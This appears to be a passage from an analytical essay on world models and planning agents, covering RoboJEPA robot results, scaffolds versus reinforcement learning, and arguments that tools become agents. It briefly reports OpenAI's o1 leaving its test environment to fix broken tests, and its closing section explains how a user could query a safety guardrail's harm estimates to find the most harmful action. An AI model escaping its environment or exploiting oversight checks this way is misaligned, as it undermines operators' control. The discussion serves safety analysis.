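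*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. It trained predictors with up to 8 billion parameters on 6,692 hours of recorded actions from 12 kinds of robots, over a hundred times as much data as V-JEPA 2 had. For each task, the robot received only a picture of the final state. The largest model succeeded in 67% of attempts to grasp an object, 50% of attempts to lift one and 27% of attempts to pick one up and place it. V-JEPA 2 had a higher success rate at picking up and placing objects, but it also had pictures of the intermediate steps.

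The planner was still the cross-entropy method, with almost the same settings for every task, so the improvement from small models to large ones came from better prediction. In a simulated kitchen, no model trained with less than about 10²² arithmetic operations could push an object towards a target. Success at moving the arm around an obstacle depended on how the models were trained. When they were trained to predict only two steps from their own output, a model with 300 million parameters scored higher than one with a billion. With ten steps, performance rose much more consistently with training compute.

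Zholus and colleagues estimate that their models perform nearly as well as the present data allow, and that further progress will probably require more varied recordings of robots acting. A robot's predictor may therefore need anywhere from 62 hours to many thousands of hours of data to be useful to a planner, depending on how much of the planning people do for the robot.

### Language models in a loop

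Language models need less conversion because text already describes actions and their results. A model that learns to continue records of a task, an observation, an action and the next observation learns to predict both which action a person would take, as a policy does, and what would happen next, as a world model does. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* shows that a single network can learn both by training to predict the next word.

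A programmer can turn a language model into an agent by adding a scaffold that runs the commands the model writes and adds the results to its text. This loop may not compare any plans, since the code carries out whatever action the model proposes. A more elaborate scaffold can ask for several actions, have the model predict the result of each, and choose the action with the best predicted result. Ordinary training on text doesn't guarantee that these predictions will be reliable for unfamiliar actions or over many steps.

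Developers can instead train the model further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when it completes tasks. This changes the model itself, which may learn to check its work or try another approach without instructions from the scaffold.

An agent's overall score doesn't show how much each method contributed. Suppose a task has ten steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it. The original model gets each step right with probability 0.9, and reinforcement learning raises this to 0.97. A better scaffold notices half of the mistakes and lets the model retry once. The chances of finishing the task are then:

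| Model | Simple scaffold | Scaffold that checks for mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 35% | 57% |
| After reinforcement learning | 74% | 86% |

The better scaffold adds 22 percentage points to the original model's score but only 12 to the trained model's. A developer who measured only the overall rise from 35% to 86% could not tell how much came from training and how much from the scaffold. That requires testing all four combinations of model and scaffold on the same tasks, with the same limit on computation.

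Results from other kinds of agents are mixed. Hamrick and colleagues' tests of MuZero, described earlier, found that search helped mainly during training, and that the trained agent usually performed almost as well without it. In robotics, planning with V-JEPA 2 did better than imitation. RoboJEPA did better than π0.5, a model that follows written instructions, at lifting objects (50% against 0%), but worse at picking them up and placing them (27% against 53%). Zholus and colleagues suspect that the word "lift" was rare in π0.5's robot data, and they warn that the two systems received different training and instructions. These results don't show how much of a language agent's performance comes from prediction and how much from planning.

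The two methods also differ in what a developer can undo. Deleting a scaffold leaves the original predictor unchanged, but if the model has had reinforcement learning, training has already selected the remaining network's outputs for the results they produce.

### Do tools tend to become agents?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argued that systems limited to giving information will lose out to systems that act. The essay was partly a reply to Karnofsky's proposal for a tool AI.

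One of Gwern's arguments is economic. If a person accounts for half of the time that each decision takes, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. As programs improve, the person also becomes less able to catch the programs' mistakes. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, they at first chose most of the moves themselves. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human errors increasingly decided games.

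The other argument is that agency makes a system better at answering questions, because learning involves choices. Suppose a cable has 1,024 sections, one of which is broken, and a test shows whether a signal reaches a given point. A system that chooses each test after seeing the last result can halve the possibilities every time and find the break in ten tests, while one that must fix its tests in advance needs 1,023 to be sure. Gwern applies the same reasoning to choosing training data, deciding how long to compute and designing new networks. An agent can also restrict itself to answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

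The economic argument is strong where speed matters and mistakes do little harm, and weaker where a mistake could be catastrophic or the law requires a person's approval. The argument about learning shows that relying on fixed data has drawbacks, but not that a system needs goals beyond finding the answer. The cable tester ranks tests by how much they reveal, and its ranking doesn't favor any particular location for the break. It becomes more worrying if its tests can change the world, since a system that chooses actions for the information they provide may then cause harm to get it.

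RoboJEPA's thousands of hours of robot data partly support the opposing view, that a predictor won't become a capable agent without extensive training in acting. So does the fact that small errors add up over a long task. But the robot data was used to train the model to predict what actions do, and the search procedure required no training. The data is therefore stronger evidence that a planner needs a particular kind of predictor than that planning takes long to learn. Gwern later added that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could already imitate agents convincingly after being trained only to predict text.

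*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, claims that training AIs to be more effective also makes them behave more like agents. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which left its test environment to fix broken tests. OpenAI had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, so the case is evidence about what that training produces, but it is little evidence about a model trained only to predict.

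### What developers can withhold

The planner takes little code, but it may need a little or a lot of additional data, depending on what the predictor has already learned about actions. A company with a video model could withhold its recordings of robots, which would make adding a planner much harder for anyone without a robot. This wouldn't work for a language model, because descriptions of what people did and what happened next are spread throughout its training text.

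Withholding the planner therefore depends mainly on controlling who can query the predictor, how often and about what. *Tools want to become agents* also warns that someone who asks a tool for the most efficient plan may get one that uses the tool itself as an agent, since the tool could be the most capable resource they have.

*llms as a planning overhang* warns that language models used as tools could make later agents more dangerous, because those agents would have a lot of planning ability available from the start. The post considers restricting agents but doubts that this would last, and suggests developing them sooner, before the available planning ability grows. Developing them sooner would be a poor choice if restrictions could hold long enough for safety methods to improve. It would also certainly bring the risks of agents forward, to reduce a later risk that may not arise.

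The Scientist AI guardrail has this problem because it must estimate how likely harm is if an untried action goes ahead, and the planning loop needs the same kind of estimate. A user who received those probabilities could search for the action most likely to cause harm. The guardrail's operators could reveal only whether it approves an action, and limit the number of questions. A cap of 100 questions would stop a loop that needs 10,000, but it might not stop a user whose language model can suggest 20 good candidates.
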